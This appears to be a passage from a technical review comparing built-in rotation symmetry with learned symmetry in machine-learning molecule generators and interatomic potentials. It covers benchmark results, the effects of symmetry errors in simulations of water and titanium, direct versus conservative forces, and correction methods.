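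Ding and Hofmann compare the method with published models on QM9. The table shows the percentage of generated molecules in which every atom has the right number of bonds. The first column of results covers models that generate coordinates directly, and the second covers models that generate latent codes. Within each column, the models without built-in symmetry use the same type of simple graph network.

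| Treatment of rotation | Coordinates | Latent codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 70.5 |
| Augmentation | 71.6 | 78.7 |
| Learned alignment | – | 85.8 |
| Built-in symmetry | 82.0 | 89.4 |

Augmentation closed a little under half of the gap to built-in symmetry in both columns, and learned alignment closed about four fifths of it. A 134-million-parameter transformer raised the result for learned alignment to 87.3%. On larger, drug-like molecules, it gave 85.0% of atoms the right number of bonds, slightly more than the best equivariant model's 84.4%. It also generated 100 small molecules in 19 seconds, while the equivariant model took 49.

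These results suggest that having to learn the same molecules in many orientations hurt the earlier generators, even though a molecule's orientation doesn't matter to their users. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because Ding and Hofmann copied the other models' results from earlier papers, and training schedules can differ. Lawrence and colleagues also found that the molecules in QM9 are already strongly aligned. The low scores in the first row show that a preferred orientation doesn't help much unless it makes the molecules easier to learn.

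### More computation or more symmetry

One comparison seems at first to favour built-in symmetry. In *Zatom-1*, Morehead, Cretu and colleagues (2026) describe a transformer that generates both molecules and crystals and learns rotation symmetry from augmentation. They also built Platom-1, a Platonic Transformer version that is exactly symmetric under the 12 rotations of a tetrahedron, and trained it with the same augmentation.

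When trained only on QM9, Platom-1 generated chemically valid molecules 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.9% for Zatom-1. Platom-1 has 23 million parameters and reached its best result after 249 epochs, while Zatom-1 has 80 million and took 399 epochs. Morehead and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that equivariant models are harder to train and generally worse.

But Platom-1 does about 3.5 times as much arithmetic per pass through the network, so its shorter training still took roughly twice as much arithmetic in total. A Zatom-1 with 300 million parameters does about as much arithmetic per pass as Platom-1, and 95.2% of its molecules were valid too, though it had the advantage of training on crystals as well as molecules. The results are strong evidence that built-in symmetry reduces the number of parameters and epochs needed, but weak evidence that it reduces total computation.

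Platom-1 couldn't use the crystal data in their existing format. Zatom-1 describes each atom in a crystal by its position as a fraction of the repeating cell's sides, and these numbers don't change when the crystal rotates. An equivariant network treats them as scalars, which have no direction, and joint training became unstable. Morehead and colleagues expect ordinary coordinates to solve the problem. The unconstrained network could learn from both formats without changes to its design.

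*Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (Vadgama, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a larger network can make up for a lack of built-in symmetry. The paper's architecture, Rapidash, can have both rotation and translation symmetry built in, or translation symmetry alone. On tasks that include generating QM9 molecules, the more symmetric versions did better, and widening the less symmetric ones narrowed the gap but did not fully close it.

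Erik Bekkers, one of the researchers behind Rapidash, raised work of this kind in reply to Joshi's prediction that generators would abandon equivariance. Joshi acknowledges that this work seems to contradict his intuition, but objects that Bekkers matched the networks by parameter count instead of by arithmetic or training time. The two other comparisons support that objection. DiTMC's versions performed about equally with equal training time, and the larger Zatom-1 matched Platom-1 with equal arithmetic per pass.

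### Easy to denoise consistently, harder to generate consistently

*Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (Nowara, Rackers and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where orientation does matter to the user. The method starts from a known drug-like molecule, adds noise, and takes a series of random steps guided by a denoising network. A final denoising step produces a new molecule. If the chemist rotates the starting molecule, the suggestions should rotate with it and otherwise stay the same.

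Researchers trained the grid-based network VoxMol with augmentation. For comparison, they trained an equivariant network, E3NN, with only 0.5 million parameters, because larger ones would have taken too long to train. An epoch took 90 minutes for E3NN and two hours for VoxMol, though VoxMol is more than 200 times as large.

Consistency under rotation was easy to learn for a single denoising step. Nowara and colleagues compared the reconstruction of a rotated molecule with the rotated reconstruction of the original. The difference was smaller than the reconstruction error even for a VoxMol with 7 million parameters, one trained on 1% of the data, and one trained without augmentation, though not for an untrained network. Small networks also predicted a molecule's asphericity, a measure of how far its shape is from a sphere, almost as consistently as the large one.

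Rotation affected generation more. The researchers ran the same process with the same noise on 100 starting molecules, with and without rotating them by multiples of 90 degrees. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for the unrotated starting molecules and the second is for the rotated ones. A molecule counts as stable if all its atoms have the right number of bonds.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Stable (%) | Unique (%) |
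|---|---|---|---|
| E3NN | 0.5 | 41 / 41 | 95 / 95 |
| VoxMol | 111 | 72 / 71 | 57 / 57 |
| VoxMol without augmentation | 111 | 66 / 61 | 75 / 83 |
| VoxMol with half the data | 111 | 75 / 70 | 46 / 53 |
| Smaller VoxMol | 28 | 67 / 64 | 77 / 81 |
| Smallest VoxMol | 7 | 53 / 49 | 90 / 92 |

Only E3NN and the full VoxMol gave practically the same results for rotated and unrotated starting molecules. With the other networks, rotating the starting molecules made the generated molecules more varied and less often stable. Nowara and colleagues measured the shift in the distribution of molecule sizes for three of these networks, and it was 9 to 21 times as large as for the full VoxMol. These changes are still modest, and the rotations were quarter turns, which are the easiest for a network that works on a grid.

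Generation is probably harder in part because it takes many steps. Each step starts from the result of the last, so a small difference between the rotated and unrotated runs can grow. If a difference of 0.001 ångströms grew by 5% per step, it would reach 0.13 ångströms after 100 steps, which could be enough to change which atoms form a bond. Nowara and colleagues instead suggest that denoising is too easy a task to make the network learn the features that generation needs, and that a network with separate internal representations for each orientation needs more capacity and data. They propose an extra training objective that would bring those representations closer together, much as TransIP does for interatomic potentials.

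The table also shows that 72% of the augmented network's molecules were stable, compared with 41% of the equivariant network's. The difference in size alone could explain this gap, since VoxMol's stability fell to 53% with 7 million parameters, still 14 times as many as E3NN has. The paper also contradicts itself about how well E3NN denoises. In the main text, E3NN has the lower reconstruction error, but the appendix states that it couldn't match VoxMol at denoising.

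VoxMol generated a larger share of stable molecules than E3NN, but also many more duplicates. If duplicates are equally common among stable and unstable molecules, about 41% of VoxMol's output consists of distinct stable molecules (0.72 × 0.57), close to E3NN's 39% (0.41 × 0.95). By this rough measure, the 28-million-parameter VoxMol had the highest share, about 52%, although its output depended slightly on the starting molecule's orientation.

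## What the remaining symmetry error does, and how it is removed

A simulation runs a network many times in a row, as a molecule generator does. Small symmetry errors can cancel over a long run, or they can push the atoms the same way at every step. Researchers can't tell which will happen from a low average error on test structures, so they have to run simulations.

### Water as liquid, ice and gas

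*Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning* (Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti, 2024) tested an early PET potential trained on 1,593 structures of bulk water, each given a new random orientation in every epoch. The paper compared the model's raw predictions with averages over a grid of rotations. The model calculates forces as the negative gradient of its predicted energy, so a failure to conserve energy can't explain any differences between the two.

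The remaining symmetry error did no measurable damage in a one-nanosecond simulation of 512 molecules of the liquid at room temperature. The molecules pointed in all directions almost equally often, and averaging over rotations did not change how neighbouring molecules were arranged or how fast the molecules diffused and turned.

Ice is more demanding because small energy differences matter. The same ice crystal can have many arrangements of its hydrogen atoms, and their energies differ by only about 0.3 meV per molecule. PET's asymmetry changed these differences by about 0.02 meV and moved the relaxed atoms by about 0.001 Å.

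The symmetry error had a visible effect on a single water molecule in a vacuum, which is unlike anything in the training data. No outside force acts on such a molecule, so its angular momentum should stay constant. An invariant energy guarantees this, because there is no torque if rotating the molecule leaves its energy unchanged. PET's energy depended slightly on orientation, and the resulting torque slowly changed the direction of the angular momentum. The simulation still ran stably for several nanoseconds. Averaging over 36 rotations and reflections greatly slowed the change but didn't stop it.

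At room temperature the molecule also preferred some orientations. Its predicted energy typically differed from the average over rotations by 2.7 meV, about a tenth of the thermal energy of 26 meV. An orientation with an energy 2.7 meV lower than another occurs about e^(2.7/26) ≈ 1.11 times as often. Averaging reduced the preference to the level of statistical noise.

The symmetry error in the forces was 1.2 meV/Å in the simulated liquid and 12 meV/Å for the isolated molecule. On the test set, which resembles the training data, it was 2.0 meV/Å, and the total force error was 17 meV/Å. Checking only the test set would have underestimated the symmetry error for the isolated molecule by a factor of six.

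### A titanium crystal that changes shape

Symmetry can determine whether the atoms in a crystal move. Titanium is body-centred cubic (BCC) at high temperature, with atoms at the corners and centre of each cube. A quarter turn about any atom leaves the crystal unchanged, so an equivariant model must predict a force on that atom that is also unchanged. The force must therefore be zero, because no other vector is unchanged by all the cube's rotations. By the same argument, the stress must be equal in all three directions. A relaxation, which moves the atoms and reshapes the cell until the forces and stresses nearly vanish, can then only make the cubes larger or smaller.

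Without thermal motion, BCC titanium is unstable, and a hexagonal structure (HCP) has lower energy. An equivariant model nevertheless leaves the BCC crystal in this unstable equilibrium. When Bigi and colleagues relaxed the same crystal with their largest PET model, its slightly uneven stress started a deformation that brought the crystal close to face-centred cubic (FCC), another common structure. Stretching the cell along one axis is enough for this, because a body-centred cell becomes face-centred when one side is √2 times as long as the other two. Relaxing the stable HCP structure produced only a tiny distortion.

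Averaging over rotations delayed the change but didn't prevent it, because an instability amplifies even a small push. If the distortion doubles at each step, reducing the push to a tenth of its size delays the change by only about three steps.

The equivariant model's answer isn't clearly better here. Neither model finds HCP, but PET at least moves away from BCC, which is not an energy minimum. Bigi and colleagues call this kind of symmetry breaking benign and possibly beneficial. But a researcher who wants to study BCC titanium itself would end up with FCC instead, and the calculated vibrations would lack the unstable ones that BCC should have.

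Bigi and colleagues tested how often relaxation breaks a crystal's symmetry by relaxing 256,963 crystals with PET, using either conservative or direct forces. They then identified each relaxed crystal's symmetry with software that ignores displacements smaller than a chosen tolerance. The table shows the share of crystals that kept their original symmetry.

| Forces | Tolerance 0.01 Å | Tolerance 0.1 Å |
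|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 70% | 88% |
| Direct | 16% | 81% |
| Direct, averaged over rotations | 77% | – |

With direct forces, 65% of the crystals failed at the strict tolerance and passed at the loose one, so most of the distortions were small. In the titanium calculations, the assigned symmetry class also depended on the tolerance. After relaxation with direct forces, the software classified the HCP crystal as hexagonal at 0.1 Å and as orthorhombic, a less symmetric class, at 0.01 Å. At 0.001 Å, it placed every freely relaxed titanium crystal, including those from conservative forces, in the least symmetric class.

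The survey has no equivariant model for comparison. Some of the crystals that lost their symmetry may have been unstable, like BCC titanium, so the 30% that failed with conservative forces may not all be errors.

A wrong symmetry classification can still disrupt automated work. Programs that plot a crystal's vibrations use the symmetry they detect to select which directions to show, so a distortion of a few hundredths of an ångström can produce a very different plot. For HCP titanium, however, the vibrations themselves hardly changed when conservative PET relaxed the crystal freely.

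### Damage that comes from direct forces

Most of the lost symmetry comes from rotation error, not from the forces failing to conserve energy. Averaging over rotations raised the 16% in the table to 77% without making the forces conservative. Rotation error is larger in the direct forces because the network has to learn how their three components change together under rotation. For conservative forces, which are the slope of an energy, it only has to learn that one number stays the same.

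Other problems remain even if the rotation symmetry is exact. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, point out that some relaxation algorithms check whether a step has lowered the energy, which makes no sense if the forces aren't the slope of that energy. Algorithms that only follow the forces may loop forever. In a simulation of moving atoms, direct forces can steadily add or remove heat. They can also push or turn an isolated molecule as a whole, even in an equivariant model, though the total force and torque are easy to subtract.

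The paper measures the lack of conservation by

λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖,

where J is the table of force derivatives, which is symmetric for conservative forces. The value runs from 0 for conservative forces to 1 for forces with no conservative part. Suppose a particle in the plane feels a spring force (−x, −y) plus a tenth of the swirling force (−y, x) from the earlier example. The table of derivatives has −1 in both diagonal entries and −0.1 and 0.1 in the others, so λ is about 0.1. Averaging over rotations leaves this force as it is, because it is already equivariant.

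*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (October 2026) tests the two properties separately. Each score in the table runs from 0 to 1. "Conservation" measures whether the force along a bond matches the slope of the energy. "Equipartition" measures whether heat spreads among the vibrations of a small cluster as thermal physics requires. The Lennard-Jones potential, a simple formula with exact symmetry and conservation, scores 0.90 rather than 1 on equipartition because the simulations are short.

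| Potential | Rotation | Conservation | Equipartition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 0.000 | 0.997 | 0.957 |
| eSEN (small), conservative forces | 0.922 | 0.992 | 0.721 |
| eSEN (small), direct forces | 0.932 | 0.006 | 0.384 |

PET fails the rotation test but passes the other two. The direct-force eSEN does well on the rotation test but fails to conserve energy, and its vibrations have the wrong amounts of heat. In this comparison, at least, direct forces harm a simulation more than missing rotation symmetry does.

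Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti also argue that energy conservation is harder to monitor than rotation symmetry. Calculating the full table of derivatives can take three force evaluations per atom. A faster check from the certification study compares the table with its transpose along eight random pairs of directions, which takes 32 evaluations regardless of the number of atoms.

The best remedy for direct forces is to use them for most steps of the simulation and correct them with conservative forces every few steps. If a conservative evaluation takes 2.5 times as long as a direct one and the simulation makes one every ten steps, ten steps take as long as 12.5 direct evaluations, instead of 25 with conservative forces alone. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti find that this method avoids the unphysical effects and keeps almost all the speed of direct forces.

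### What a rotation score of zero means

Most potentials with built-in rotation symmetry score above 0.98 on rotation in the certification study, while PET, Orb and AllScAIP score near zero. The study calculates the score as follows:

1. Take a cluster of 13 atoms of one element and predict its energy and forces.
2. Rotate the cluster in eight random ways and predict them again.
3. Average the change in total energy, in meV, and the mismatch between the new forces and the rotated old ones, in meV/Å.
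4. Add the two numbers to get d. The score is e^(−d).

The study repeats this for ten elements and averages the scores. The scale is strict: if the energy changes by 0.5 meV and the forces by 0.5 meV/Å, d is 1 and the score is already down to 0.37. The study also sets a pass mark of 5 meV for the energy and 5 meV/Å for the forces. A model exactly at that mark has d = 10 and a score of 0.00005, which the results would show as 0.000. A model with an error of 1,000 meV would also show 0.000, so a reported zero doesn't distinguish a small asymmetry from a very large one.

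PET's rotation score can be inferred from its overall score, which is the fourteenth root of the product of 14 test scores, each counted as at least 10⁻¹². The overall score is 0.11 and the other 13 scores are known, so the rotation score must be close to that minimum. This means d is above 24 for all ten elements. PET therefore fails the study's own pass mark, and not only because the score is strict. Without the rotation test, its overall score would be about 0.76.

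Still, a d of 24 may be harmless. If half of it came from the energy, that would be 12 meV across 13 atoms, less than 1 meV per atom. But 24 is only a lower bound, and the true value could be much higher. The test also uses isolated clusters, while this PET model was trained on crystals, so the asymmetry may be larger in this test than in the materials the model was built for.

The study recommends adding rotated copies to the training data of models that fail. That can't be enough for PET, which already trains on randomly rotated structures.

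Models with built-in symmetry can also fall short of a perfect score. Meta's UMA models score between 0.65 and 0.91, which corresponds to a d of roughly 0.1 to 0.4. Rounding can cause part of such an error, since many of the models calculate in single precision. Two EquiformerV2 models, which are equivariant by design, score only 0.05 and 0.02.

A user can repeat the test on a relevant structure with nine model evaluations and compare the errors in meV with the energy differences that matter. An energy error of 3 meV hardly affects how often a molecule takes one shape or another at room temperature, where the thermal energy is 26 meV. In ice, however, differences of 0.3 meV per molecule between hydrogen arrangements matter, so the same error could change which arrangement looks most stable if it differed between them. Bigi and colleagues stopped the relaxations in their large survey when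 the forces fell below 50 meV/Å, but they relaxed titanium to 0.01 meV/Å, which is low enough for a tiny asymmetry to show.

### What the remedies take

The table lists corrections for rotation and reflection errors in a trained model. "Extra evaluations" counts additional runs of the network for each structure.

| Remedy | Extra evaluations | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 36 rotations and reflections | 35 | Reduces the asymmetry of the forces at least tenfold | Not exact |
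| Average over a structure and its inverted copy | 1 | Makes inversion symmetry exact | Leaves the rotation error |
| Rotate at random before each simulation step | None | Removes preferred orientations in liquid water | Adds noise |
| Remove forces that the crystal's symmetry forbids | None | Keeps the crystal's symmetry | The user must know the symmetry |
| Refit the output weights | None after refitting | Halves the symmetry error of the stress | Little effect on other outputs |

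Averaging on a grid takes the most computation. In Langer and colleagues' tests on water, the error kept shrinking as the grid grew from 18 to 36, 75 and 150 rotations and reflections. For direct forces on Matbench Discovery, averaging reduced PET's structural error from 0.099 to 0.072 Å. Conservative forces reached 0.070 Å without averaging, so averaging didn't fully make up for the disadvantage of direct forces.

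Whether averaging cancels an unconstrained network's speed advantage depends on how often it is needed. Langer and colleagues found that the asymmetric part of PET's energy changes slowly as the atoms move, so they averaged only every tenth step and used raw forces in between. Averaging over 36 rotations and reflections on this schedule takes about 4.6 evaluations per step instead of 36.

If an equivariant network takes k times as long per evaluation, an unconstrained network that averages over K rotations every m steps is faster when

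1 + K/m < k.

With k = 3, roughly the ratio for PET and eSEN, and K = 36, m has to be more than 18, so averaging every tenth step would make the unconstrained network slower than the equivariant one. With k = 10, it would still be faster when averaging every five steps. Faster software for equivariant networks lowers k and makes frequent averaging harder to justify. A user who averages only occasionally, to check that the asymmetry is still small, keeps almost the full speed.

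A single random rotation before each step takes no extra evaluations. It works because errors in the same direction at every step add up, while errors in random directions mostly cancel. Over 1,000 steps, errors of one unit each add up to 1,000 units if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 32 if their signs are random. In Langer and colleagues' simulation of liquid water, random rotations gave results indistinguishable from those with grid averaging.

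The random rotations make the forces slightly noisy, and the total energy drifted by a few tens of meV per molecule per nanosecond. A thermostat, which adds or removes heat to hold the temperature constant, compensated for the drift and kept the average temperature within 0.2 K of its target. The method suits simulations with a thermostat, but not ones that have to conserve energy exactly. The fluctuating forces also make it harder to relax a structure to a tight tolerance.

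For a crystal with known symmetry, removing the forbidden forces is better still. Rotating BCC titanium by one of its own symmetries gives back the same crystal, so the program can average rotated copies of the output without running the network again. If PET predicts stresses of 1.00, 1.02 and 0.98 along the three axes, the average over the cube's symmetries is 1.00 along each. In Bigi and colleagues' calculations, this kept titanium in its original structure with both conservative and direct forces. Like an equivariant model, it also keeps an unstable crystal in its original structure. It doesn't help with a liquid or a molecule that has no symmetry of its own.

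Inversion is easy to correct even for an asymmetric structure because its group has only two elements. Some rotation-equivariant models also need this correction. In the certification study, UMA and eSEN predicted small shear stresses in a crystal whose mirror symmetry forbids them. Such stresses can slowly tilt the cell in a long simulation that lets it change shape. Averaging the stress over the crystal and its inverted copy removes the forbidden shear stresses to numerical precision.

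### Correcting the weights instead of the predictions

A developer can also reduce the asymmetry once, before releasing the model. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* does this by refitting PET's last layer, which is linear. Suppose that layer predicts an energy θ₁a + θ₂b from two hidden features, where a stays the same under rotation and b varies over the orbit with a variance of 0.04. The squared equivariance error is then 0.04 · θ₂². The refit minimises

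prediction error + γ · squared equivariance error,

so a larger γ pushes θ₂ towards zero. If b also carries information about the energy, some accuracy is lost. Because the layer is linear, the best weights follow directly from a least-squares calculation. It takes about as much computation as one rotation-averaged prediction for each training structure.

The refit improved most of PET's outputs only a little. The exception was the stress, which the network had learned only late in training. There the refit halved the symmetry error and raised the prediction error by less than 1%. The paper suggests the same correction for the neutrino-detector network whose labels sometimes change under rotation, but doesn't test it.

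Refitting the last layer can't supply angular detail that the hidden layers never learned. To supply it, the paper adds a small symmetric component at the input that replaces each direction vector with spherical harmonics, standard functions that describe finer angular detail. These are the angular features that let PET learn the order-8 part of the electron density. The rest of the network stays unconstrained. The added component takes almost no extra computation and makes the symmetry easier to learn, but it doesn't make it exact.

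Langer and colleagues suggest penalising asymmetry during training as well. The network would predict the same structure in several orientations, and training would pull each prediction towards their average. The penalty can be computed without knowing the correct prediction, so developers could include unusual structures, such as isolated molecules, without running quantum-mechanical calculations on them. But each training step would require evaluating the network several times, and asymmetry on structures that developers left out would remain uncorrected.

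### Uses that need a guarantee

Langer and colleagues warn that no amount of testing can rule out inputs on which an asymmetric model fails badly. If a developer tests 1,000 random structures and finds no serious symmetry error, the developer can be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than about 0.3% of similar structures. But a one-nanosecond simulation with half-femtosecond steps evaluates the model two million times, so up to about 6,000 evaluations could still have serious errors. If the simulation reaches structures unlike the tested ones, even this limit no longer applies. This happened with the water molecule in a vacuum, where the asymmetry was large enough to see.

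A few thousand slightly asymmetric forces may not matter for an average property of a liquid. Guaranteed symmetry matters more when a single wrong step changes the outcome or when the correct value is exactly zero. In a gas-phase reaction, the molecules' rotation can affect whether they react, so a false torque can change the result. An undistorted carbon dioxide molecule has no dipole moment because of its symmetry, so any nonzero value is qualitatively wrong. Errors can also go unnoticed in automated screening, where a program may relax and classify hundreds of thousands of crystals that nobody inspects.

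Built-in rotation symmetry rules out errors of this kind on every input, apart from rounding and numerical approximations, but it doesn't guarantee good predictions. The certification study fine-tuned a small MACE model on 572 calculations of a defect in molybdenum disulfide. Of the three fine-tuning methods, letting all the weights change gave the lowest force error on held-out structures, and the model's rotation symmetry stayed exact. But when this model was used to simulate a related sulfur crystal at 300 K, the crystal heated up to nearly 2,000 K within 100 steps and the simulation broke down at step 140. Simulations with the original MACE and the two more cautiously fine-tuned versions completed all 10,000 steps.

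An unconstrained network can also gain exact symmetry by averaging over reference frames that rotate with the atoms, instead of over a fixed grid. This is efficient for a network that processes each atom's neighbourhood separately. But PET passes messages between neighbourhoods, and the frames of two neighbouring atoms generally don't match. Using this method with PET would require either redesigning the messages or treating everything that can influence an atom as one large neighbourhood, which Langer and colleagues think would take a great deal of computation.
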